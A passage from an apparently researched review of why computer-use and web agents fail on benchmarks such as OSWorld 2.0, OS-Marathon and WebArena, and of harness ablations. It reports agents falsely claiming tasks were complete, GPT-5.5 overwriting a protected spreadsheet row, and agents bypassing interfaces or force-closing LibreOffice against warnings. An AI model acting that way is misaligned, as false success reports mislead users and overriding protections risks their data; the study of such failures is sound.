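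| 5–14 | Clicks "Submit" ten more times | The message stays on the screen |
| 15 | Reports that the kettle's return is complete | The shop has no record of a return |

The earliest-failure rule classifies this run as a grounding failure, because at step 2 the agent planned the right action but clicked the wrong link. Someone skimming the run would probably blame the ten useless clicks instead. The agent also overlooked the toaster's name, ignored an error message and reported a success that hadn't happened, but the count includes none of these mistakes.

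The rule shows a developer where the run first went wrong. It also makes skills used late in a run, such as checking the finished work, look better than they are, because an earlier mistake has often already determined the run's label.

Applying the rule takes judgement. The agent could have gone back from the toaster's page, so one annotator might blame the click and another the failure to notice where it led. Agreement on causes was accordingly modest. A standard measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

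κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of runs on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The two models agreed on 92.7% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.71, which implies that they would have agreed on about 75% by chance. Their kappa for causes was only 0.41.

People also found the labelling hard. On the 104 runs they labelled, kappa for verdicts was 0.59 between the two human groups, and between 0.19 and 0.32 for each human group paired with a model. These figures understate agreement across all 150 runs, because the 104 include every run on which the models disagreed.

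The counts are therefore decent evidence of large differences, such as 36 useless repetitions against nine grounding errors. The difference between planning loops (20) and broken requirements (18) is too small to establish which is more common. Repeating a useless action is also hard to distinguish from repeating a useless plan, so their combined total of 56 runs, or 46%, is more reliable than either count alone.

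### Why lost state is rare in one study and common in another

In *OSWORLD 2.0*, Yuan and colleagues found that the agents they tested generally coped with clicking and writing code. But the agents lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped verification.

For three of the models, Yuan and colleagues also recorded whether each run reached a particular difficulty and failed because of it, so that failures weren't attributed to skills the run never tested. The models were weakest when they had to work out something the instruction didn't mention, keep track of many items, resolve conflicting information or keep up with changes.

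In one workflow, the agent fills in a purchase order according to rules a manager posted in a team chat. While the agent works, new messages make an exception for one item, raise the hardware budget and change the approved vendor. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 left the existing rows intact but missed a colleague's approval of a Salesforce purchase.

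In the audit by Dong and colleagues, lost state caused two of 122 failures. Allowing for chance, the true share in runs like these is unlikely to be above 6%. Differences in the tasks, the age of the models and the rule for assigning causes could explain the gap between the studies.

The tasks probably matter most. OSWorld 2.0's workflows take an agent about ten times as many steps as the original tasks, so it has far more to remember. Yuan and colleagues also chose workflows that depend on memory. In 43 of the 108, the agent must track many items, and in some, new messages arrive partway through. WebArena's tasks have no such interruptions, so an agent can't fail by missing one.

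The instructions differ too. According to Snorkel AI, which helped with the project, the original OSWorld told agents not to ask questions and to do their best with what they had, so an agent that guessed was following its instructions. In OSWorld 2.0, agents can ask the simulated user, so guessing counts as a mistake.

*OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of task length more directly. In its 100 tasks, the agent repeats much the same procedure for each of many items, such as entering receipts in an expense form. In some tasks it must then fill in a summary or email the result. GPT-5.4, the best agent tested, completed 16.2% of the tasks that people finish within 100 steps, but only 6.8% of the longer ones. The lower rate on longer tasks doesn't necessarily reflect poor memory, because more steps also mean more chances to misclick.

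The age of the models could matter because an agent that gets stuck on a button never gets far enough to have much to remember. As models get better at basic operation, failures should move to later parts of the task. *CUADebug*, an anonymous draft paper, partly tests this. Its annotators looked for the earliest cause of failure in each of 184 failed runs on the original OSWorld by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.5.

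| Cause | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen 3.5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and control | 76 | 15 | 19 | 110 |
| Perception | 25 | 8 | 3 | 36 |
| Grounding and interaction | 11 | 6 | 8 | 25 |
| Environment or tool | 13 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| All | 125 | 29 | 30 | 184 |

Reasoning and control problems caused 60% of these failures, and trouble operating page controls caused only 14%. This is consistent with newer models failing less at basic operation, but the older agents in the other audit also rarely failed for that reason. The reasoning category combines lost context, false memories, broken constraints and misjudged progress without separate counts, so it doesn't show whether newer models lose state more often.

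Part of the gap comes from how the two teams assigned causes. Yuan and colleagues could list every weakness they saw in a run, while Dong and colleagues had to choose one. The teams also classify some failures differently. If an agent forgets to name a file correctly, Yuan and colleagues count this as losing track of a constraint, while Dong and colleagues count it as breaking a requirement of the task.

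In a recording, lost state could easily be mistaken for a planning loop. *MemGUI-Bench*, a memory test for agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes agents that lose track of which steps they have completed and then repeat or skip some. Snorkel AI likewise lists repeated work among the signs of lost state in OSWorld 2.0.

If lost state had caused every broken requirement and every planning loop in the older audit, it would account for 18 + 20 + 2 = 40 of the 122 failures, or 33%. This rough upper limit is certainly higher than the true share, but it shows that the choice of labels could hide a substantial problem.

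Longer tasks and the choice of labels both seem to be part of the explanation. Newer models plausibly have an effect too, but this is largely untested. A better test would be to run one model on short and long tasks and have the same annotators label its failures under both schemes.

### Operating form controls

Failures with controls are usually visible in the screenshots. The agent presses the button next to the one it intended, or finds the right target but uses it wrongly. In an example from *CUADebug*, the agent has to turn faint slide numbers red. It clicks once on a number, which selects the surrounding frame instead of the text, and formats the frame. Many steps later the number is still grey, but the agent reports success.

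In the 2025 runs, nine of 122 failures began with the wrong control and six with misuse of a tool or its limits, together 12%. In *CUADebug*, grounding and interaction accounted for 9% of failures for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 27% for Qwen 3.5, although the last two figures come from only about 30 runs each.

These figures are shares of failures, so they don't show how often an ordinary click goes wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured that step by step. Its 305 desktop tasks are divided into 2,814 subgoals, most of which depend on earlier ones. For each step in a set of recorded runs, people marked which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. This produced 67,264 labels and took more than 5,000 hours.

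Questions this specific are easier to answer consistently than "what caused the failure?", and pairs of annotators had kappas between 0.85 and 0.99. The benchmark's scores come from a model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which Wang and colleagues tested against the human labels. The judge was right about whether the agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for an independent human reviewer. It was much worse than people at recognising progress, with an average F1 score of 74.7, compared with 94.1 for people.

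The table shows the share of clicks, drags and keyboard actions that made progress, according to this judge. The last two columns give the average number of steps an agent spent on a possible subgoal it failed to complete and on an impossible subgoal.

| Model | Clicks | Drags | Keyboard | Steps on failed subgoals | Steps on impossible subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% | 18.9 | 32.2 |
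| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.9% | 92.9% | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 8.2 | 17.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 29.6% | 11.3% | 41.4% | 62.8 | 24.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 72.4% | 53.9% | 76.6% | 19.9 | 22.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% | 64.3 | 80.7 |

Newer models click and drag more effectively. The share of useful drags rose from 41.0% with Opus 4.7 to 74.3% with Opus 4.8, and the share of useful clicks more than doubled between two similarly sized Qwen models. These gains are too large to be explained by errors in judging, although differences of two or three points mean little. The figures also understate how accurately the models click, since a well-aimed click on the wrong menu makes no progress.

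Claude Opus 5 completed every possible subgoal in 75.7% of tasks, compared with 83.4% for the top Opus model on the original OSWorld. Opus 4.8 did slightly better, at 77.7%, a difference of only about six tasks. These results suggest that the strongest agents can operate most ordinary controls most of the time.

Moving controls, such as the pop-up in OSWorld 2.0's hotel booking, are an exception. Only six of the 108 workflows have this kind of difficulty. It comes from the delay between the agent looking at the screen and acting, so more accurate clicking wouldn't help.

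### State tracking

An agent that has lost track of its task may repeat a step, skip one, or keep working from outdated information. These failures are harder to spot in a recording than a missed click, because each action can look sensible by itself.

They are also hard to count. The 1.6% in the older audit is the only direct figure here, and it comes mostly from short tasks. *OS-Marathon* shows that the problem may be much more severe in repetitive work. Wu and colleagues scored individual fields, complete entries (such as all the fields for one receipt) and whole tasks.

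| Agent | Fields correct | Entries correct | Whole tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.3% | 51.4% | 11.5% |
| Agent S2.5 with GPT-5 | 33.5% | 23.4% | 2.8% |
| UiPath with Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.9% | 16.4% | 0.6% |
| People | 88.4% | 80.5% | 82.6% |

People completed a slightly higher share of whole tasks than of individual entries, which suggests that the two scores use different standards. The human row is therefore only a rough guide, but the gap between 11.5% and 82.6% is still very large.

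GPT-5.4 could usually fill in a field but often failed to get through all the documents in a task. In one task, it had to enter five documents in an insurance form. It entered two and moved on to the closing email, where it put the subject in the "To" field, attached nothing and never pressed send. Wu and colleagues found that agents often choose the next document opportunistically rather than in a set order, which makes it hard to know whether any are left.

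An agent can also stop early because it never planned to do every item, so not all of these failures are due to memory. Either way, an agent that returns only two of a customer's five faulty items has failed, even if it handles both returns perfectly.

There is little evidence on whether newer models have reduced the problem. Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen considerably since June 2026, so newer models probably keep better track of long tasks, but the published totals aren't broken down by skill. On workflows where information changes partway through, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had partial scores of 46% and 45%, each slightly below the model's overall average.

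### Recovery from wrong clicks

Poor recovery is the most common problem in the older runs. In nearly half of the real failures (36 useless repetitions and 20 planning loops), the agent repeated something that hadn't worked.

Yuan and colleagues divided runs on OSWorld 2.0 into blocks of five steps and classified the activity in each. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from errors and repairing them. The agents left most of their workflows unfinished, and in some runs they noticed a problem and carried on without fixing it, so the low figure probably doesn't mean that they had few mistakes to repair.

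Agents can also recover in harmful ways. In about a third of 216 runs, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 went around the visible interface when they met an obstacle. One agent repeatedly forced LibreOffice, an office program, to close and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. On a shop's website, an equally blunt agent might submit an order again because the first confirmation was slow.

Newer models spend fewer steps on impossible subgoals. In *OSWorld-Pro*, the average fell from 32.2 steps for Opus 4.7 to 12.1 for Opus 4.8 and 9.5 for Opus 5. This is good evidence that newer models recognise sooner when something can't be done. The judge is unreliable at spotting impossible subgoals, but Wang and colleagues used human labels to decide which subgoals were possible.

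Opus 5 may have saved some steps by giving up on subgoals it could have completed. It spent fewer steps than Opus 4.7 on possible subgoals that it failed, but it also completed a smaller share of the possible subgoals (85.6%, compared with 91.0%). Opus 5 still gets stuck occasionally. In one run it spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions, although it eventually completed every subgoal.

How easily an agent can recover from a mistake also depends on the software. In *OS-Marathon*, GPT-5.4 got 66.5% of entries right in web forms, 29.0% in spreadsheets and 24.0% in documents. Wu and colleagues suggest that web forms are easier to recover in because they limit what an agent can do and most mistakes are reversible, whereas one stray drag can ruin a spreadsheet. Mistakes in a web form are harder to reverse once the agent presses "Submit", however. The tasks also differ in other ways. For example,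 the spreadsheet tasks include grading exam papers, which is harder than copying a receipt.

### Multi-page dependencies

When an agent fails to carry information between pages, the form often looks complete but contains a wrong value. In one *OS-Marathon* run, Agent S2.5 with GPT-5 had to file an expense report. It clicked the prominent "Upload Receipt" button before opening any receipts. It then made up a date and later an amount, because it had never read the figures.

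Under the earliest-failure rule, this counts as a planning error, although the visible result is false data in a form. None of the coding schemes has a separate category for multi-page dependencies, so there is no direct count of how often they cause failure. The best available substitute is to compare tasks that use different numbers of applications.

| Agent | Entries correct, two applications | Three applications | Four applications |
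|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.0% | 34.7% | 31.6% |
| Agent S2.5 with GPT-5 | 39.9% | 15.4% | 0.0% |
| People | 82.6% | 79.9% | 76.5% |

People did almost as well with four applications as with two, while GPT-5.4's score fell by more than half. This is fairly strong evidence that combining information from several places is harder for agents than for people. The extra applications may not be the only cause, because insurance and education tasks require more cross-checking and involve more complicated documents.

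GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-5 at every level. Part of the gain could come from the harness, since GPT-5.4 used its own built-in computer controls and GPT-5 ran inside Agent S2.5. In WebArena-Pro, the strongest agents' performance also dropped less than other agents' on tasks that involve several applications. Newer agents probably still fail in these ways, but less often.

### Verification before stopping

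An agent that skips verification typically ends its run by confidently reporting a result that the last screenshot contradicts. An agent that does verify may check the wrong thing. Wu and colleagues describe how a message such as "Invoice submitted successfully" can lead an agent to conclude that the whole job is finished when it has entered only one of several invoices.

In the older audit, eight failures began with the agent stopping too early and four with a missing or faulty check, or 10% in total. This almost certainly underestimates how often agents fail to verify their work. In the hypothetical return, the agent wrongly reported success, but the run would count only as a grounding error. Whenever an agent claims success in a failed run, it has missed a chance to find the mistake, whatever caused it.

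In OSWorld 2.0, agents spent 9.8% of the five-step blocks on verification, about as much as on carrying out the task itself (10.1%). However, their checks often don't cover what matters. On the expenses workflow, agents cross-checked the bank charges but still submitted claims with wrong fields or incomplete documents.

No study here compares older and newer models on verification alone, but GPT-5.4's unfinished insurance form shows that models from 2026 still have problems with it. Yuan and colleagues found the same problem in every model family they tested in June 2026.

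## Experiments that change one part of the agent

Recorded runs suggest where agents fail, but not how to fix them. To test a possible cause of failure, researchers change one part of an agent, keep everything else the same and run it again. The experiment is called an ablation when they remove parts or add them back one at a time. Most ablations on web agents used models from 2024 and 2025, so the success rates are out of date, but the gains may still be evidence about the harness.

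### One model in several harnesses

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) lists a success rate of 13.1% on WebArena for a plain GPT-4o agent. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) reports 54.6% for GPT-4o in a harness that compares possible actions and can return to an earlier page.

At each page, WebOperator has GPT-4o propose up to three actions, each from a slightly different prompt. It rejects actions that can't work, such as clicking a disabled button. GPT-4o then scores the remaining actions against a checklist of subgoals that it wrote at the start. WebOperator merges duplicates, adding their scores, and puts the actions in a queue with untried ones from earlier pages. When choosing from the queue, it prefers actions that are easy to reverse, such as opening a link, and puts off those that might change the site's data.

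If the chosen action belongs to an earlier page, WebOperator opens a new browser tab to go back to it. It loads the nearest page that it can reach by web address alone, then repeats the remaining steps, such as filling in a field, and compares each page with a stored copy. If a page doesn't match, it closes the tab and picks another action. An agent that had opened the April order instead of the March one could return to the order history this way.

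This search accounts for only part of the gap between 13.1% and 54.6%. WebOperator also used a later version of GPT-4o and added a reworded instruction with subgoals and warnings, as well as examples from earlier runs on the same websites. It called the model several times per step to propose and score actions.

The size of WebOperator's gain also depends on the baseline. Other plain GPT-4o agents have scored 14.8%, 15.0% and 21.1% on WebArena, and *WebNavigator* lists one at 31.4% in BrowserGym, the software WebOperator runs on. Compared with that agent, WebOperator's gain is 23 points instead of 41.

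Dihan and colleagues' own ablation is a better guide. They added WebOperator's parts one after another and tested each version on the same 155 WebArena tasks. The task counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Version of the agent | Tasks completed | Success rate | Actions generated per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 74 | 47.7% | 9.3 |
| Rules out impossible actions | 83 | 53.5% | 8.7 |
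| Compares several varied proposals | 85 | 54.8% | 25.3 |
| Adds simple tree search | 80 | 51.6% | 24.8 |
| Full WebOperator | 93 | 60.0% | 31.3 |

Together, the parts tested in this experiment added 12 points. Almost half of the gain came from ruling out impossible actions, which also made the agent slightly more efficient. The version with simple search completed five fewer tasks than the version before it, although a difference that small could be due to chance. With the rules for choosing the next action from the queue, the agent completed 11 more tasks, which was most of the later improvement.

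Ruling out impossible actions probably helps 2026 models less than earlier ones, because they operate ordinary controls more reliably. WebOperator completed 63.6% of 129 WebVoyager tasks on live websites, but only three of them were on Amazon or Booking, so this result is weak evidence of how well it carries out transactions.

### Tree search and the danger of going back

Koh and colleagues' 2024 search method is simpler but takes more computation. The harness samples 20 actions from the model for the current page and keeps the five most common. It carries out each one and adds the resulting pages to a list. It takes the most promising page from the list, scores it and repeats the process from there. The search ends when a page scores above a threshold or when the harness has examined 20 pages. The agent moves to the best page found and, if the task isn't finished, starts another search.

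The harness scores a page by prompting GPT-4o 20 times to judge whether the agent has succeeded, is on the right track or has failed. These verdicts count as 1, 0.5 and 0, and the score is their average. For example, eight successes, six verdicts of "on the right track" and six failures give a score of (8 + 3)/20 = 0.55.

| Benchmark and model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, GPT-4o | 18.9% | 26.4% |
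| VisualWebArena, Llama 3 70B | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| WebArena, GPT-4o | 15.0% | 19.2% |
| WebArena, Llama 3 70B | 7.6% | 10.1% |

All these agents could take at most five actions, not counting exploration. Even so, GPT-4o with search did better on VisualWebArena than GPT-4o without search, which scored 19.8% when allowed 30 actions.

Koh and colleagues varied one setting at a time on a sample of 200 VisualWebArena tasks. GPT-4o completed 24.5% without search, 32.0% when each search could examine five pages, and 37.0% when it could examine 20. When they instead ran the whole task several times and picked the best attempt, the success rate levelled off at about 30%, so going back partway through seems more useful than starting again. Replacing GPT-4o's page scores with the benchmark's own success checks raised the success rate to 43.5%. Better scoring would therefore help, but on more than half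 the tasks the search apparently never reached a successful page.

Searching 20 pages takes up to 20 times as many model calls as acting directly. It is also slow, because the harness returns to an earlier page by resetting the environment and repeating every action that led there. The browser's "Back" button isn't enough, since it can lose text that the agent has typed.

Going back to an earlier page is unsafe once an action has changed the site's data. Suppose an agent submits a return for a toaster by mistake and then goes back to the order page. The browser displays the old page, but the shop still has the return on record. If the harness later repeats steps that include the submission, it may create a second return. In a real shop, the harness can't prevent this by resetting the database first.

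Dihan and colleagues deal with this by monitoring the browser's network traffic. If an action sends the kind of request that normally changes stored data, WebOperator discards all the earlier pages and starts a new search from the current one. This stops it from relying on outdated pages, but it doesn't undo the toaster's return. WebOperator also tries to identify risky actions before taking them. It treats most buttons as risky and links as safe, so it would miss a link that cancels an order. Only about 37% of the actions it flagged changed anything.

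Simple search probably helps 2026 models less than it helped GPT-4o. In the WebOperator ablation, it didn't improve an agent that already completed more than half of the tasks. Newer models also abandon dead ends sooner on their own. However, WebTactix, which has the highest reported score on WebArena, still explores several routes.

### More steps or longer reasoning

An agent can use extra computing power to think longer before each action or to take more actions. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 62 WebArena tasks, using Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, with a limit of 30 steps per run. The basic agent reasoned briefly before each action and completed 23.8% of the tasks.

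Agents often skip verifying their work. To get more actions, one experiment had the agent check again whenever it declared a task finished. It reversed its decision about a quarter of the time. In one run, it had stopped because the right address was on the screen. On checking again, it identified the task as changing the customer's address and clicked the edit button.

Having the agent check again raised its success rate to at least 28%. With a similar amount of computing, longer reasoning and choosing among several sampled actions each raised it by less than three points. Shen and colleagues argue that another action can reveal new information, while more reasoning only reworks information the agent already has. The experiment was small, so a gain of five points is only about three tasks. Repeated checking also led the agent to replace some correct answers with wrong ones.

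They then trained the model to make better use of extra steps. Agents trained with a limit of five steps learned quickly but tended to stop too early. Those trained with 20 learned more slowly and at first wandered around the site. Shen and colleagues therefore raised the limit during training, so that in round *i* it was:

*h*ᵢ = min(10 × *i*, 30)

The limit is 10 steps in the first round, 20 in the second and 30 from then on.

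| Training | WebArena | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 55.8% |
| Limit of 10 steps | 23.8% | 59.1% |
| Limit of 30 steps | 19.0% | 45.2% |
| Limit rising from 10 to 30 | 26.1% | 64.8% |

The rising limit was clearly better than a constant limit of 30. Its lead over a constant limit of 10 is less certain, and on WebVoyager's Amazon tasks it did much worse, with 48.3% against 74.1%. Shen and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes searched the web or visited other sites instead of using a site's own filters, which is unnecessary when it is already on the right shopping site.

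More recent training studies use a wider range of websites. For *WebGym*, Bai and Taymanov (2026) assembled nearly 300,000 tasks of varying difficulty. They tested their agent only on websites it had not seen in training, which makes it harder for the agent to benefit from memorising a menu. In *Weblica*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter agent on replayed and synthetic websites and found that it also improved with more computing per task.

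A larger step budget doesn't help every agent. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps on OSWorld 2.0, whose workflows take a person hours. It completed about 13% of the 108 workflows each time, so the step limit was evidently not what stopped it from finishing more. A higher limit did help Claude Opus 4.6 on Odysseys. WebOperator's success rate on WebArena rose from 24.4% with five steps to 54.6% with 20, but five steps is too few for many WebArena tasks.

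Yuan and colleagues also tested batched actions, which let an agent send several clicks or keystrokes before it sees the next screenshot. Batching raised Claude Opus 4.8's completion rate from 18.5% to 20.6%, a gain of about two workflows that could be due to chance. Batching makes sense for filling in a row of ordinary fields but is riskier when the page may change between actions, as with a moving pop-up.

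### Observations and actions

*AgentOccam* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) kept the same model and changed only the information it received and the actions it could take. With GPT-4 Turbo, these changes raised the success rate on WebArena from 16.5% to 43.1%. The agent didn't search through alternative routes or receive worked examples.

They removed actions that the model used badly, such as hovering and switching tabs, and added a few simple ones, such as taking a note. They turned off scrolling and gave the agent the whole page. Then they shortened the page's text by removing repeated labels, and kept only the relevant parts of earlier pages in the agent's history. Finally, they added two planning actions, one to start a new subplan and one to abandon a plan that wasn't working. The table shows the effect on 190 WebArena tasks of adding each change to the previous ones.

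| Change | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Simpler set of actions | 25.8% | 23.2% |
| Whole page, no scrolling | 30.0% | 24.2% |
| Shorter page text | 34.7% | 30.0% |
| Selected history | 36.8% | 32.1% |
| Planning actions | 44.2% | 33.7% |

The simpler set of actions improved results the most for both models. It also lengthened the average run on the full benchmark from 6.2 steps to 13.3, so part of the gain could have come from the agent no longer giving up so early, rather than from having fewer distractions. With the planning actions, GPT-4 Turbo completed about 14 more tasks but Gemini only three more, so even within 2024 the value of these actions seems to have depended on the model.

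Yang and colleagues chose these changes because language models' training had included few web actions. Developers now train models to use computers, so removing hovering or scrolling probably matters less than it did. Harness design still affected the 2025 models in Princeton's tests, where GPT-5 did better in SeeAct and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in Browser Use. Developers therefore probably need to test a design with each model.

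An agent can also bypass the page and use a site's programming interface, a set of commands meant for other software. *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared three GPT-4o agents on WebArena. One used only the browser, one used only programming interfaces, and a hybrid could switch between them at any step.

| Site | Browser | Programming interface | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code hosting | 12.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
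| Shop | 10.2% | 25.1% | 25.7% |
| Shop administration | 22.0% | 20.3% | 41.2% |
| Forum | 10.4% | 18.9% | 51.9% |
| All tasks | 14.8% | 29.2% | 38.9% |

In one task, the agent had to count a user's changes to a code project. The browser agent ran out of steps while scrolling through a long list, but the interface agent found the answer with three lines of code. In another task, the agent had to delete a product's negative reviews. The interface had no command for that, so the hybrid agent used the interface to find the product and the browser to delete the reviews.

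The result depends heavily on the commands each site provides. The code-hosting site has 988, while the forum originally had 18. Song and colleagues wrote 13 more for the forum, which raised the interface agent's success rate there from 9.4% to 18.9%. A customer's agent can't add missing commands to a real shop, and Song and colleagues note that Amazon has none for shopping.

The hybrid agent also cost more, at about $1.40 per task compared with $0.10 for the browser agent. Each successful task cost about $3.60 with the hybrid agent and $0.70 with the browser agent, although these figures are based on rounded published costs. Much of the extra cost came from reading long lists of commands, so a cheaper model would reduce it.

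This gain may well persist or grow, since newer models are much better at programming, and Epoch AI found that agents with tools for running code scored higher on OSWorld. But it applies only where a site permits such access, and it isn't evidence that the agent has become better at using a checkout page.

### A map of the site

AgentOccam's changes didn't help with tasks that involve more than one website. The modified agent completed seven of WebArena's 48 multi-site tasks, compared with eight for the original. *WebNavigator* tests whether agents struggle with these tasks because they don't know where the right pages are.

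Before any task begins, an ordinary program without a language model explores each site from its home page. It clicks the controls, saves a screenshot of every page it finds and records which action leads from one page to another. On later pages it tries only the controls that weren't on the previous page, which avoids much repetition.

During a task, the agent describes the page it wants, such as "page to edit product information". The harness retrieves the 30 screenshots that best match the description, and a model picks one. A program then follows the shortest recorded route to that page. In one multi-site task, the agent has to show the route from Allentown to the home of a customer, Amanda Kim. It goes to the customer's record in the shop's administration pages, notes the address, and then goes to the map's directions page.

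| Harness and model | Multi-site tasks | All WebArena tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentOccam, GPT-4o | 25.0% | 42.9% |
| WebNavigator, GPT-4o | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| WebNavigator, Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| WebNavigator, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.9% | 63.3% |

With the same model, WebNavigator completed 24 multi-site tasks and AgentOccam completed 12. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not be due to the map alone, because WebNavigator also has a smaller set of actions and manages the browser's tabs itself. Switching from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same harness added another 11 completed tasks, so the model mattered almost as much as the harness.

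Two narrower tests support the idea that the map helps. On the forum, with GPT-4o running the agent, extending the map from pages one click from the home page to pages up to four clicks away raised the success rate from 63.2% to 75.5%. On multi-site tasks, Gemini's success rate fell from 72.9% to 54.2% when the agent was sent straight to the best-matching screenshot instead of having a model choose among the 30 screenshots.

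A map helps an agent find the page that holds an item number, but the agent still has to remember the number and type it correctly. With Gemini, 58.7% of failures happened after the agent had reached the right page, while 12.4% came from choosing the wrong page or none. None of the multi-site failures came from choosing the wrong page. Difficulty finding pages therefore seems to explain much of the earlier weakness on multi-site tasks, but less of the weakness that remains.

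The advantage should still exist for 2026 models on large, unfamiliar websites, because even a stronger model has no advance information about a private site's menus. It is probably smaller on familiar kinds of online shops. The best agents on WebArena-Pro, which run in harnesses built for general coding, complete more than half of the tasks that span several applications.

### Gains that don't add up

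Improvements measured separately can overlap. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo on all 812 WebArena tasks with their own changes, with SteP, and with both. SteP adds 14 strategies that people wrote for these websites.

| | Without SteP | With SteP |
|---|---|---|
| Original observations and actions | 16.5% | 33.3% |
| AgentOccam's observations and actions | 43.1% | 41.1% |

By itself, SteP added 16.8 points and AgentOccam added 26.6. If the gains were independent, the combination would score 16.5 + 16.8 + 26.6 = 59.9%. It scored 41.1%, slightly less than AgentOccam alone. The interaction between two changes *A* and *B* is:

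*I* = *S*(both) − *S*(*A*) − *S*(*B*) + *S*(neither)

Here *S* is the success rate, so *I* = 41.1 − 43.1 − 33.3 + 16.5 = −18.8 points. The calculation is rough because SteP also changes how the agent organises its work, but the overlap is too large to ignore. Some of SteP's advice was useful, such as a warning not to press "Submit" after drafting an email to the shop, but other advice sent the agent away from a forum it had already found.

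An ablation that adds parts in a fixed order can't show how much their effects overlap. AgentOccam added planning actions last, so their measured gain applies to an agent that already had shorter pages and a better history. They might have helped the original agent more, or not at all.

The effect of changing one part of an agent can also depend on the model. A 2026 model that already plans well may gain little from a planning tool that helped GPT-4 Turbo, or may do worse because the tool interrupts it. Comparing a new model in a new harness with an old model in an old one can't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Separating them requires testing both models in both harnesses, on the same tasks and with the same limit on computing, and repeating the runs enough times to tell a gain of a few points from chance.
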